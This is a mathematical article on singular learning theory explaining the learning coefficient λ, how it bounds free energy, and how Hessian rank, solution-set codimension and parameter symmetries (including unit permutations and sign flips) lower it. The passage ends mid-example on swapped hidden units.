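# Which kinds of parameter redundancy lower the learning coefficient

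## What the learning coefficient measures

The learning coefficient λ measures how complex a statistical model is. It is smaller when more of the model's parameter settings do almost as well as the best one. In the models of classical statistics, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it is usually smaller, because many different settings of the weights produce the same function. Sumio Watanabe defined the coefficient in 2001, and it became the central quantity of singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such models. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold (RLCT).

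### Loss, excess loss and the solution set

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter w. For a neural network, w is the list of all D weights, and p(y|x, w) is the probability that the network with those weights assigns to output y on input x. The data come from an unknown true distribution q.

The population loss L(w) is the average of −log p(y|x, w) over fresh data from q. Mean squared error and cross-entropy both fit this definition, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the same average over the n training examples.

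The excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − min L, and the parameters with K(w) = 0 form the solution set, W₀. If some setting of the weights reproduces q exactly, the truth is called realizable, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another.

### The volume law

Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space where K(w) ≤ ε. As the tolerance ε goes to zero this region closes in on W₀, and λ describes how fast. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) derives the law

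V(ε) ≈ c₀·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1),

where c₀ is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number between 1 and D. One can also recover λ alone, as the limit of log V(ε) / log ε.

The law requires K to be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU meet this condition. ReLU has a kink at zero and is not analytic, so the theorem does not automatically cover ReLU networks. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) leave this gap open in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*.

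Three simple loss functions show where the exponent comes from. The first is K = w₁² + w₂². The points where K ≤ ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. The area has ε to the power 1 and no logarithmic factor, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

With a single parameter and K = w⁴, the condition becomes |w| ≤ ε^(1/4). This interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For K = w², the interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. K = w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so more parameters are near-optimal and λ is lower.

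The last case is K = w₁²w₂⁴ on the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1. K is zero along both axes. For a fixed nonzero w₂, K is at most ε when |w₁| ≤ √ε / w₂². When |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), this bound exceeds 1, so the whole width of the square is included, giving a strip of area 4ε^(1/4). Integrating over the remaining values of w₂ adds 4ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. The total is 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

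At ε = 10⁻⁸, the near-optimal region of w₁²w₂⁴ (exponent 1/4) fills about 2% of the square, compared with about eight billionths for the disc of w₁² + w₂² (exponent 1).

None of these three has a logarithm, but a closely related example does. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, takes a loss of the form w₁²w₂² and finds an area of order √ε·log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because both axes contribute the same power of ε.

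*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) gives a shortcut for any loss that is a single product of powers. If the loss in coordinates u is u₁^(2k₁)···u_D^(2k_D) and the volume element has a factor |u₁^(h₁)···u_D^(h_D)|, then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For w₁²w₂⁴, the volume element has no extra factor, so the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, and λ = 1/4 as before.

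The loss w₁² + w₂² is a sum, so the shortcut does not apply directly. Substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and multiplies the volume element by |u₁|. The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero, so it does not affect the ratio. The ratio for u₁ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the result for the disc. A theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that substitutions of this general kind exist for every analytic K, but finding them by hand is feasible only for small models.

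Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, interpret the exponent in terms of information. When m = 1, multiplying the tolerance by a factor a multiplies the volume by a^λ. Halving an already small tolerance therefore shrinks the region by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying a parameter inside it takes λ more bits.

### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the distribution responds to small changes in w, is positive definite. Otherwise, the model is singular. When the truth is realizable, the Fisher information matrix at a solution equals the Hessian of K, the matrix of K's second derivatives.

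In a regular model, W₀ is a single point and K rises quadratically from it in every direction. The region K ≤ ε is then approximately a D-dimensional ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(D/2), so m = 1 and λ = D/2, with each parameter contributing 1/2 to λ. How steeply K rises affects c₀ but not the exponent.

The toy losses fail to be regular in two different ways. The function w⁴ has a single minimum, but its second derivative there is zero. The minima of w₁²w₂⁴ fill two lines. Watanabe gives the general result that λ is strictly below D/2 if the Hessian has determinant zero at some solution and the prior gives that solution positive weight. The size of the gap depends on the details of K.

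### Free energy and prediction

λ matters mostly for its role in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior φ(w), a density over parameters chosen before seeing data, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed examples under each parameter. Dividing this product by its integral over all parameters gives the posterior. The integral is the probability of the data under the model as a whole, and its negative logarithm is the free energy, Fₙ. A model with lower free energy than another predicted the data better.

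For large n, Watanabe proved that

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability,

where w₀ is any point of W₀. The volume law explains the middle terms. Relative to a perfect solution, a parameter w carries a weight of roughly exp(−nK(w)), so only parameters with K(w) below about 1/n count for much. Their volume is V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of that is λ log n − (m−1) log log n.

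In a regular model the penalty is (D/2) log n, the term that the Bayesian information criterion uses to penalize extra parameters, and in a singular model it is smaller. With a million examples, log n is about 13.8 and log log n is about 2.6, so changing λ by one changes the penalty several times as much as changing m by one.

The same calculation applies to separate regions of one model's parameter space. Watanabe shows that the free energy is, to leading order, the smallest value of nL + λ log n across regions, where L is a region's lowest loss and λ is its learning coefficient. If one region fits better by 0.001 per example but its λ is larger by 5, the posterior concentrates in the region with the smaller λ until n / log n passes 5,000, at around 55,000 examples, and then jumps to the better-fitting region.

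The learning coefficient λ is also related to prediction error, measured as the divergence from the truth to the model's predictions averaged over the posterior. In the realizable case, the expected error is λ/n to leading order, so a regular model with 1,000 parameters has an expected error of about 500/n, and a singular model of the same size has less. However, the choice of model and prior that minimizes free energy does not necessarily minimize prediction error.

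Both formulas also depend on the assumption that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio stays within a constant multiple of its mean. This holds when the truth is realizable. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data.

A second limit is that the formulas describe Bayesian learning, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent. Muta and Imaizumi partly address this with a non-Bayesian guarantee that involves λ. For any trained parameter close enough to a global minimum of the population loss, however the training found it, they bound the gap between population and training loss by a term proportional to √(λ/n), plus a term that depends on the size of the neighbourhood. This is much weaker than λ/n, because the second term does not shrink as data accumulate.

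### Local and global coefficients

A trained network has one parameter setting, so it is useful to define a version of λ at a single point. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, at a minimum w* is the exponent obtained by counting volume only inside a small ball around w*, with loss measured relative to L(w*). Muta and Imaizumi define it as the limit as the ball shrinks, and prove that the value stops changing once the ball is small enough. Researchers can estimate the LLC in large networks by sampling parameters near w*.

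The global coefficient is the smallest local coefficient on the solution set. Local coefficients can differ, as they do for the loss w₁²w₂⁴. Near (0, ½), the loss behaves like w₁²/16, which is quadratic in one direction and constant in the other, so the local coefficient is 1/2. Near (½, 0), it behaves like w₂⁴/4, and the local coefficient is 1/4. At the origin it is also 1/4. The global coefficient is therefore 1/4, even though the local coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on the line w₁ = 0 except at the origin.

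All these points have zero excess loss, but as Levine explains, the share of posterior weight near those with the smallest local λ grows with n. If two points have the same λ, the one with the larger m has more volume around it.

### Changing coordinates

The learning coefficient stays the same under any change of coordinates that is smooth and has a smooth inverse, as Lau and colleagues show in a short proof. Near any given point, such a change stretches small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. The old and new versions of V(ε) therefore differ by at most a bounded factor, which can change c₀ but not the exponents λ and m. The volume at a fixed ε can change, and so can the curvature. For example, substituting w = 10v turns w² into 100v², which multiplies the second derivative by 100 but leaves λ at 1/2.

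λ can change if the inverse is not smooth. For example, the substitution w = v³ is smooth and one-to-one, but its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero. The substitution turns the loss w² into v⁶, and with volume measured evenly in v, the exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/6. So the way an architecture encodes a function can change λ, even when the set of available functions stays the same.

### Which redundancies count

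A network can owe its surplus of equivalent parameters to several causes, and it would be rash to assume that each of them lowers λ. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) studies networks with polynomial activations, where the set of computable functions has singular points of its own. One would expect λ to drop there. Graziani proves that at some of these points it keeps exactly the value that it has at a typical function. The question is which kinds of redundancy change λ, and by how much. There are five candidates:

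- Discrete symmetries produce separate copies of a solution, as when two hidden units trade places along with all their weights.
- Continuous symmetries let a parameter slide along a curve or surface without changing the function, as when one doubles the weights into a ReLU unit and halves the weights out of it.
- Solution branches can meet, as the two axes do for w₁²w₂⁴.
- Higher-order flatness occurs where the loss does rise away from the solution set, but more slowly than a quadratic, as with w⁴.
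- Data-dependent degeneracy is freedom that exists only because of the particular inputs or target, such as a weight that reads an input which is always zero.

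## Splitting the reduction into three parts

A regular model with D parameters has λ = D/2, so the total effect of redundancy on a singular model is D/2 − λ. To divide this reduction among its causes, one can compare λ at a solution with three whole numbers that are usually easier to find:

- The Hessian rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the loss rises quadratically from the solution.
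- The codimension, c, is D minus the dimension of the largest piece of the solution set W₀ through the solution. It counts the independent directions that lead off that piece.
- The orbit dimension, g, measures continuous symmetry. The orbit of a parameter is the set of parameters that a symmetry can carry it to, and g is the dimension of the orbit at a typical point of the same piece.

With λ standing for the local coefficient at the solution, these numbers satisfy

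r/2 ≤ λ ≤ c/2 ≤ (D − g)/2.

Graziani's example of a single hidden unit with a power activation shows all of them. If the activation is squaring, the network computes w₁(w₂x)². When the target is the zero function, its excess loss is proportional to w₁²w₂⁴, the toy loss of the previous section. Every second derivative of the loss is zero at the origin, so r = 0. The solution set consists of the two axes, so c = 1. Multiplying w₂ by a nonzero number t and dividing w₁ by t² leaves the function unchanged. This symmetry moves points along each axis but fixes the origin, so g has to be computed at a typical point, where it equals 1. The chain becomes 0 ≤ 1/4 ≤ 1/2 ≤ 1/2.

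### Rules for comparing exponents

The proofs of these inequalities need only a few general facts about λ. Lin (2010) proves several of these facts in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*.

The learning coefficient λ is monotone in the loss. If two non-negative losses K₁ and K₂ vanish at the same point, and K₁ ≤ C·K₂ near that point for some positive constant C, then λ for K₁ is at most λ for K₂. This holds because every nearby parameter with K₂ ≤ ε also has K₁ ≤ Cε, so K₁ has at least as much near-optimal volume, and C does not affect the exponent of ε in that volume.

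If a loss K is the sum of two non-negative losses that depend on separate parameters, the integral of exp(−nK) factors into two integrals, so the two learning coefficients add. A direction in which the loss grows quadratically contributes 1/2 to λ, a quartic direction 1/4, a sixth-power direction 1/6, and a direction in which the loss does not change contributes nothing. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If K is instead the product of two such losses, λ is the smaller of their coefficients.

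The last fact is that, for a fixed loss, λ at a solution is never larger than λ at the solutions arbitrarily close to it. A small enough ball around w* has an exponent equal to the local value at w*. If w′ is any other solution inside that ball, a small ball around w′ fits within the larger one. The smaller ball cannot contain more near-optimal volume, so its exponent is at least as large as the one at w*. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the fibers of the multiplication map*, state this property as lower semicontinuity, which means that λ can drop abruptly at a special solution but cannot jump up there.

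Muta and Imaizumi's calculations for a linear network give an example. The network multiplies a three-number input by a 2×3 matrix V and then by a 10×2 matrix U, so D = 26. The target is a matrix of rank 1, which a single hidden unit could produce. λ is 7 at solutions where U has rank 2 and V has rank 1, and 10.5 where the ranks are reversed. Shrinking the unused column of U to zero in the first case, or the unused row of V in the second, leads to solutions where both matrices have rank 1. λ at these solutions can therefore be at most 7, and it is exactly 7.

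The comparison applies only to a single loss, since a new target gives a new K. It also assumes that the solution lies in the interior of the parameter region. If a boundary passes through the solution, λ depends on the boundary's shape. In one of Lin's examples, restated for the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ at the origin is 1/3 if the region is the wedge 0 ≤ w₁ ≤ w₂ and 1/4 if it is the wedge 0 ≤ w₂ ≤ w₁.

The global coefficient is the smallest local one, so λ at any solution is an upper bound on it. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) points out that finding the exact value requires checking every solution. In the linear network, stopping at a solution with λ = 10.5 would overestimate the global coefficient by 50%.

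### Why λ is at least half the Hessian rank

Muta and Imaizumi prove this bound at any local minimum of an analytic loss. Their main tool is the splitting lemma, which separates the quadratic part of a loss from everything flatter. Set the loss to zero at the minimum, and the construction goes as follows:

1. Rotate the coordinates so that u holds the r directions with positive curvature and v holds the D − r directions with none.
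2. For each fixed v near the solution, find the value of u at which the gradient in u is zero. The implicit function theorem guarantees that there is exactly one nearby and that it varies smoothly with v. These points form the floor of a valley. Measure u from the floor.
3. Above the floor, the loss now rises by uᵀBu, where the matrix B varies with u and v but stays positive definite near the solution. Replacing u by B^(1/2)u turns this rise into |u|².

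In the new coordinates,

K = |u|² + R(v),

where R(v) is the height of the valley floor. R is non-negative, and its value, gradient and second derivatives are all zero at the solution. The change of coordinates has a smooth inverse, so it leaves λ alone. Since K ≥ |u|², and |u|² is a sum of r squares with coefficient r/2, monotonicity gives λ ≥ r/2.

By the sum rule, λ equals r/2 plus the learning coefficient of R. If the valley floor is level, R contributes nothing and λ = r/2. Otherwise λ is larger than r/2. In the linear network, at solutions where both matrices have rank 1, the Hessian rank is 12. In suitable coordinates R is |a|²|b|², where a has nine entries and b has two. The factors have coefficients 9/2 and 1, so by the product rule R has coefficient 1, and λ = 6 + 1 = 7.

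### Why λ is at most c/2, and c at most D − g

To prove the middle inequality, we choose coordinates near a smooth point of the largest piece of W₀ so that the piece is the set u = 0, where u has c entries. K is zero on the piece and non-negative around it, so its first derivatives vanish on the piece. Hence K ≤ C|u|² nearby for some constant C, and monotonicity gives λ ≤ c/2. If the solution is not a smooth point of the piece, there are smooth points arbitrarily close to it. These points satisfy the bound, so the solution does too, by the comparison of neighbours.

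The bound λ ≤ c/2 holds for real analytic functions that do not change sign. An excess loss never changes sign, so the bound applies here. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi state it for every real analytic function, which is too broad. The function f(x) = x vanishes at a single point of the line, so c/2 = 1/2, but its coefficient is 1 according to one of their own examples.

The right-hand inequality holds because a symmetry leaves the network's function unchanged, so it maps solutions to solutions. The orbit of a typical point of the largest piece therefore lies in W₀ and has dimension g. The piece must then have dimension at least g, so D − c ≥ g.

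### The three-part identity

Adding and subtracting g/2 and c/2 splits the reduction into three terms:

D/2 − λ = g/2 + (D − g − c)/2 + (c/2 − λ).

The term g/2 comes from symmetry. The term (D − g − c)/2 comes from extra flat dimensions, which are dimensions of the solution set that the symmetry does not account for. The remainder, c/2 − λ, comes from higher-order flatness or from an irregular crossing, where branches of the solution set meet in a more complicated way than coordinate planes do. The chain of inequalities guarantees that none of the three terms is negative.

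The five kinds of redundancy do not match these terms one to one. Continuous symmetries enter through g. Discrete symmetries add nothing to g because their orbits are isolated points. Higher-order flatness and the meeting of branches can affect only the last term. Degeneracy from the data can enlarge the solution set or flatten the loss around it, so it may appear in either of the last two terms.

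*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) describes a two-coin model that has both extra flat dimensions and higher-order flatness. The data are the number of heads in two tosses of a fair coin. The model picks one of two coins and tosses it twice. With probability 1/2 − τ it picks the first coin, whose chance of heads is 1/2 + θ₁. Otherwise it picks the second, whose chance of heads is 1/2 + θ₂. The model has three parameters, so D/2 = 3/2.

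If both coins are fair, it makes no difference which one the model picks, so near the origin the solution set is the line θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, along which τ varies freely, and c = 2. If both coins lean towards heads, the average number of heads shifts and the loss rises quadratically. If they lean in opposite directions by equal amounts and τ = 0, the average stays the same and only the spread changes, by an amount proportional to θ₂², so the loss grows like θ₂⁴. At τ = 0, Kurumadani's expansion is a² + 8θ₂⁴ plus smaller terms, where a = θ₁ + θ₂. This gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

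The model has no rescaling or rotation symmetry, so g = 0. The reduction of 3/4 then consists of 1/2 from the free direction τ and 1/4 from the quartic direction.

Inserting an invertible 2×2 matrix and its inverse between the two layers of the linear network leaves its output unchanged. This gives g = 4, so symmetry lowers λ by 2. If U has rank 2 and V has rank 1, we can choose coordinates in which the second row of V is zero. The ten entries in the second column of U then have no effect on the output. The symmetry already accounts for two of these free entries, and the other eight lower λ by a further 4. If U has rank 1 and V has rank 2, the free entries are instead the three in the second row of V. The symmetry again accounts for two, and the third lowers λ by a further 1/2.

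| Solution | D/2 | r/2 | λ | Symmetry | Extra flat dimensions | Higher-order flatness or irregular crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-unit network, target x² | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One-unit network, target zero, at the origin | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two-coin model | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Linear network, U of rank 2, V of rank 1 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
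| Linear network, U of rank 1, V of rank 2 | 13 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Linear network, both of rank 1 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The identity holds for any values of g and c because they cancel, so it is a way to divide up the reduction rather than a theorem. The division between the first two terms depends on what one counts as a symmetry. In the two-coin model, three parameters describe a distribution over three outcomes, which has only two degrees of freedom. Even a typical distribution is therefore produced by a whole curve of parameters, and near the origin one can construct a nonlinear symmetry that moves along these curves. Counting it would move 1/2 from the second term to the first. The division also depends on which piece of W₀ one uses, if two pieces tie for the largest and have different orbit dimensions. Neither choice changes the total.

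The terms also do not predict what would happen if one removed a redundancy. Fixing w₂ = 1 in the one-unit network removes its symmetry. With the target x², D/2 then falls from 1 to 1/2 and λ stays at 1/2, so the symmetry term disappears and nothing else changes. With the zero target, the only remaining solution is w₁ = 0, where λ is 1/2. Before w₂ was fixed, the minimum λ was 1/4, at the origin, so removing the symmetry also removed the higher-order flatness.

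### When counting flat directions is enough

If the solution set is smooth near a solution and the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leads off it, then r = c, so the lower and upper bounds are equal and λ = c/2. Counting the dimensions of the solution set is then enough to find λ. If the symmetry also accounts for all of those dimensions, then c = D − g and every inequality in the chain becomes an equality.

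Kurumadani gives a two-parameter example of this, a classifier whose output depends only on the product (1 + a)(1 + b). The target product is 1, so the solutions form a curve. In the coordinate ã = a + b/(b + 1), the curve becomes the straight line ã = 0, and (1 + a)(1 + b) − 1 = (b + 1)ã. Near the origin, b + 1 is close to 1, so the loss behaves like ã² and λ = 1/2.

The same mechanism explains Graziani's finding that λ can keep its usual value at a singular point of the set of computable functions. Suppose the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has full rank, D − g, at every parameter that produces the target. By the constant rank theorem, there are coordinates near each such parameter in which the map keeps D − g of the coordinates and drops the rest. The loss is comparable to the sum of the squares of the coordinates it keeps, so λ = (D − g)/2. At one singular point where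 Graziani knows all the solutions, they form three separate orbits, each of full rank, with D − g = 8 and λ = 4. The set of functions is singular there, but λ depends only on the loss near individual parameters, and the singularity doesn't affect the loss near any of them.

A smooth solution set alone is not enough, as the two-coin model shows. Kurumadani gives a formula for smooth points of W₀ that covers both cases. Suppose the loss is quadratic in r of the c directions leading off the solution set, and of order 2s in all the others. Under a non-degeneracy condition,

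λ = r/2 + (c − r)/(2s).

This equals c/2 only if every direction is quadratic. The two-coin model has c = 2, r = 1 and s = 2, which gives 3/4 again.

A quadratic loss is not necessary for λ = c/2 either. In the linear network with both matrices of rank 1, the solution set has crossing branches and r/2 is only 6, yet λ and c/2 are both 7. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that the global coefficient equals c/2 for linear networks of any depth. Networks with tanh units can have solutions where λ falls below c/2.

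### What a zero eigenvalue is worth

Counting a reduction of 1/2 for each of the Hessian's D − r zero eigenvalues gives only an upper bound on the total reduction, because it assumes λ = r/2, which the splitting lemma shows is only a lower bound on λ. The count can be too high because a quartic direction also has a zero eigenvalue, even though it isn't completely flat. For the two-coin model, the count gives a reduction of 1, but the true reduction is 3/4. For the linear network with both matrices of rank 1, it gives 7, but the true reduction is 6.

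The error has a limit, because R cannot start with a cubic term. A cubic changes sign, and R is non-negative. So R grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance in D − r variables, its coefficient is at most (D − r)/4, and

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (D − r)/4.

On average, then, a zero eigenvalue lowers λ by at least 1/4 and at most 1/2. For polynomial networks, Graziani sharpens the upper bound on λ to (D − g + r)/4 at parameters whose orbits have the full dimension g. Each of the g zero eigenvalues along the orbit lowers λ by exactly 1/2, and the others lower it by between 1/4 and 1/2 on average. So if the rank r is less than D − g at such a parameter, λ is less than (D − g)/2.

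In trained networks, it is also hard to decide which eigenvalues are zero. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports the complete Hessian spectrum for five small recurrent networks with 4,611 parameters each. A few directions carry almost all of the curvature, and the participation ratio, which estimates how many, averages 23.2. The other eigenvalues shrink gradually across nine orders of magnitude, with no gap to mark where the flat directions begin, so the number counted as zero depends on the threshold.

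Muta and Imaizumi suggest using the inequality in the other direction. Since r ≤ 2λ, an estimate of λ limits how many eigenvalues can really be positive, and the rest can be treated as zero. They tried this on small GELU networks, at parameters where the network outputs zero. The eigenvalues again decayed gradually, and twice the estimated λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large ones. On ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover, the results did not clearly support the bound.

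## Discrete symmetries: copies of a minimum, and what happens when the copies merge

Discrete symmetries, such as swapping two hidden units, can turn one solution into an enormous number of separate copies.

### Permutations and sign flips

In a network with one hidden layer of H tanh units, unit i has incoming weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and outgoing weights aᵢ, and it adds aᵢ·tanh(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) to the output. The order of the terms in a sum does not matter, so all H! permutations of the units, along with their weights and biases, give the same output. Tanh is also odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of wᵢ, bᵢ and aᵢ together leaves the output unchanged too. Each unit therefore has two equivalent versions, and the permutations and sign changes together form a group with H!·2^H elements.

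In deeper networks, the counts for the layers multiply. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) counts 1.31·10²⁵⁴ copies for a single layer of 128 tanh units. The sign flip needs an odd activation, so GELU units have only the permutations. Attention heads can also be permuted, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains. A layer with 12 heads has about 479 million orderings.

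For most tanh networks, permutations and sign flips produce all the equivalent parameter settings. A network is irreducible if every unit has nonzero incoming and nonzero outgoing weights, and no two units share the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, prove that two irreducible networks with one hidden layer compute the same function only if permutations and sign flips turn one into the other. They also show that every permutation or sign flip except the identity changes an irreducible network's parameters, so the copies are all distinct.

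*Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) proves that, for tanh networks of any depth, the derivative of the function with respect to the parameters has full rank exactly when the same conditions hold in every layer, which is true at almost every parameter. At a solution that meets these conditions, every small step changes the outputs to first order, so the loss rises quadratically in every direction. The Hessian therefore has rank D, and λ = D/2.

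For example, a network with 10 inputs, 100 tanh units and one output has 1,201 parameters. If the target is an irreducible network of this size, there are about 10¹⁸⁸ solutions, but λ is 600.5, the same as in a regular model.

### A constant factor in the integral

The free energy shows why the copies have no effect on λ. Let Z(n) be the integral of exp(−nK(w))φ(w) over all parameters, where φ is the prior. We can cut the parameter space into H!·2^H regions that each hold one version of every irreducible network. One such region contains the networks whose units all have a positive first weight and stand in increasing order of that weight. Permutations and sign flips carry this region onto each of the others without changing volumes or the loss. If the prior is also symmetric, as a Gaussian with equal variances is, every region contributes the same amount Z₁(n), and

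Z(n) = H!·2^H·Z₁(n).

Taking minus the logarithm gives a free energy equal to that of one region minus log(H!·2^H). The subtracted term does not depend on n, so it does not change the terms λ log n and (m−1) log log n, and λ and m stay the same.

Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, give this argument for the automorphisms of a graph, the relabellings of its nodes that preserve its edges. The factor multiplies the integral over the whole parameter space, although they describe it as multiplying the local integral. A small ball around one irreducible solution contains no other copy, so the local integral there does not change.

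The constant can still be large. For H = 100 it is about 433 nats (units of information measured with natural logarithms), of which 364 come from the permutations and 69 from the sign flips. This has the same effect as lowering λ by about 31 with a million examples, but by only 16 with a trillion. In the network with 1,201 parameters, the penalty λ log n at a million examples is about 8,300 nats, so the constant offsets roughly 5% of it.

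Whether the constant appears depends on the prior. If we keep only one region and rescale the prior so that it integrates to 1 there, the prior density in that region rises by a factor of H!·2^H, which exactly compensates for the lost copies. *Folded Transport MCMC* (Hu, 2026) applies the same rescaling to a posterior to sample from a single region. Deleting the copies this way leaves the free energy unchanged, so the 433 nats are a correction to calculations that include only one copy under the original prior, and having the copies gives the network no advantage.

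### Evidence and sampling with finite data

The correction matters when someone compares two models by their evidence, the probability that each assigns to the data. Suppose we estimate the evidence for a 50-unit and a 100-unit tanh network from one copy of the best solution in each, and both solutions are irreducible. The estimates omit 183 nats for the smaller network and 433 for the larger, which biases the comparison by 250 nats against the larger one. This bias equals a difference in fit of 0.00025 nats per example with a million examples, or 0.025 with ten thousand.

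Statisticians met this problem first in mixture models, which describe data as coming from several components whose labels are interchangeable. Marin and Robert (2008), in *Approximating the marginal likelihood in mixture models*, fitted mixtures of normal distributions to the speeds of 82 galaxies. They used a method due to Chib, which picks one parameter and divides the likelihood times the prior by an estimate of the posterior density there. If a sampler stays near one copy, it overestimates this density by a factor equal to the number of copies, and it underestimates the evidence by the same factor. Marin and Robert corrected the error by averaging the density estimate over all relabellings:

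| Components | Log evidence, uncorrected | Log evidence, corrected | Difference | Log of the number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −116.37 | −115.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −105.14 | −103.35 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 4 | −104.19 | −102.66 | 1.53 | 3.18 |
| 5 | −103.91 | −101.93 | 1.98 | 4.79 |

With two or three components, the error is the logarithm of the number of copies. With four or five, it is much smaller. Marin and Robert attribute this to the copies lying closer together, so that the sampler already moves between several of them. Adding the full logarithm would then overcorrect.

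One copy is enough for making predictions, because all copies predict the same thing. Wiese and colleagues proved this for any symmetric prior and tested it on a network with three layers of 16 tanh units. The network has about 2.58·10⁵⁴ copies of each solution, but its averaged predictions settled after 1,274 samples, each from a separate run of the sampler.

Estimating λ does not require sampling the other copies either. If a posterior is proportional to exp(−τK)φ, the average of K under it is minus the derivative of log Z with respect to τ, so a constant factor in Z, such as the number of copies, has no effect. A sampler confined to one copy therefore gives the same average loss as one that visits every copy, and the standard estimator of the local learning coefficient uses only that average.

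Variational inference is more vulnerable. It fits a simple distribution, often a Gaussian, to the posterior by maximizing a lower bound on the log evidence. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) compares an approximation that covers one copy with one that covers all of them. Under the paper's conditions, the two make the same predictions, but the bound for the single copy is looser, by the logarithm of the number of copies if they do not overlap. This gap closes when the approximation reverts to the prior, so maximizing the looser bound favours approximations that ignore the data. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) reports that a Gaussian can also settle between two copies, where the network computes a different function and predicts worse.

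### When two copies merge

A fixed point of a symmetry is a parameter that the symmetry leaves unchanged. Copies of a solution can merge there, and the exponent can change when they do.

The simplest example is a network that multiplies its input x by the same weight w twice, so that its output is w²x. Reversing the sign of w does not change the function, and the only fixed point is w = 0. If the target is θ²x, the excess loss is, up to a constant factor,

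K = (w² − θ²)² = (w − θ)²(w + θ)².

When θ is not zero, there are two minima, at θ and −θ. Near w = θ, the second factor is close to 4θ², so K behaves like 4θ²(w − θ)², and λ = 1/2. By symmetry, λ is also 1/2 at −θ. When θ = 0, the two minima merge at the fixed point, the loss becomes w⁴, and λ = 1/4.

In both cases the group has the same two elements and, with a symmetric prior, Z is exactly twice the integral over positive w. That integral shrinks like n^(−1/2) if θ is positive and like n^(−1/4) if θ is zero, so the exponent depends on the target.

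With finite data the change is gradual. The barrier between the two minima has height K(0) = θ⁴, so the near-optimal region K ≤ ε is a single interval until ε drops below θ⁴. When θ = 0.1, the barrier height is 0.0001. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.01 then shrinks the region's length from 2.01 to 0.66, roughly matching an exponent of 1/4. Lowering it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ shrinks the length from 0.020 to 0.002, matching an exponent of 1/2. Since the posterior concentrates where K is below about 1/n, the two minima behave like one quartic minimum until n reaches about 10,000.

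A minimum at a fixed point does not always have a lower λ. If the target is −θ²x with θ not zero, the network cannot reproduce it, and the loss is smallest at w = 0. The excess loss is then (w² + θ²)² − θ⁴ = 2θ²w² + w⁴, which is quadratic near zero, so λ = 1/2. Here λ is lower only when the network computes the target exactly at the fixed point.

### Identical units and zero units

Swapping two units works the same way. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) points out that a swap is a mirror reflection, because it preserves the sum of the two units' parameters and reverses the sign of their difference. Its fixed points are the networks in which the two units are identical.

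Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, illustrate the swap with a toy loss in which each unit has one parameter. Near its minima, the loss is proportional to

(w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)².

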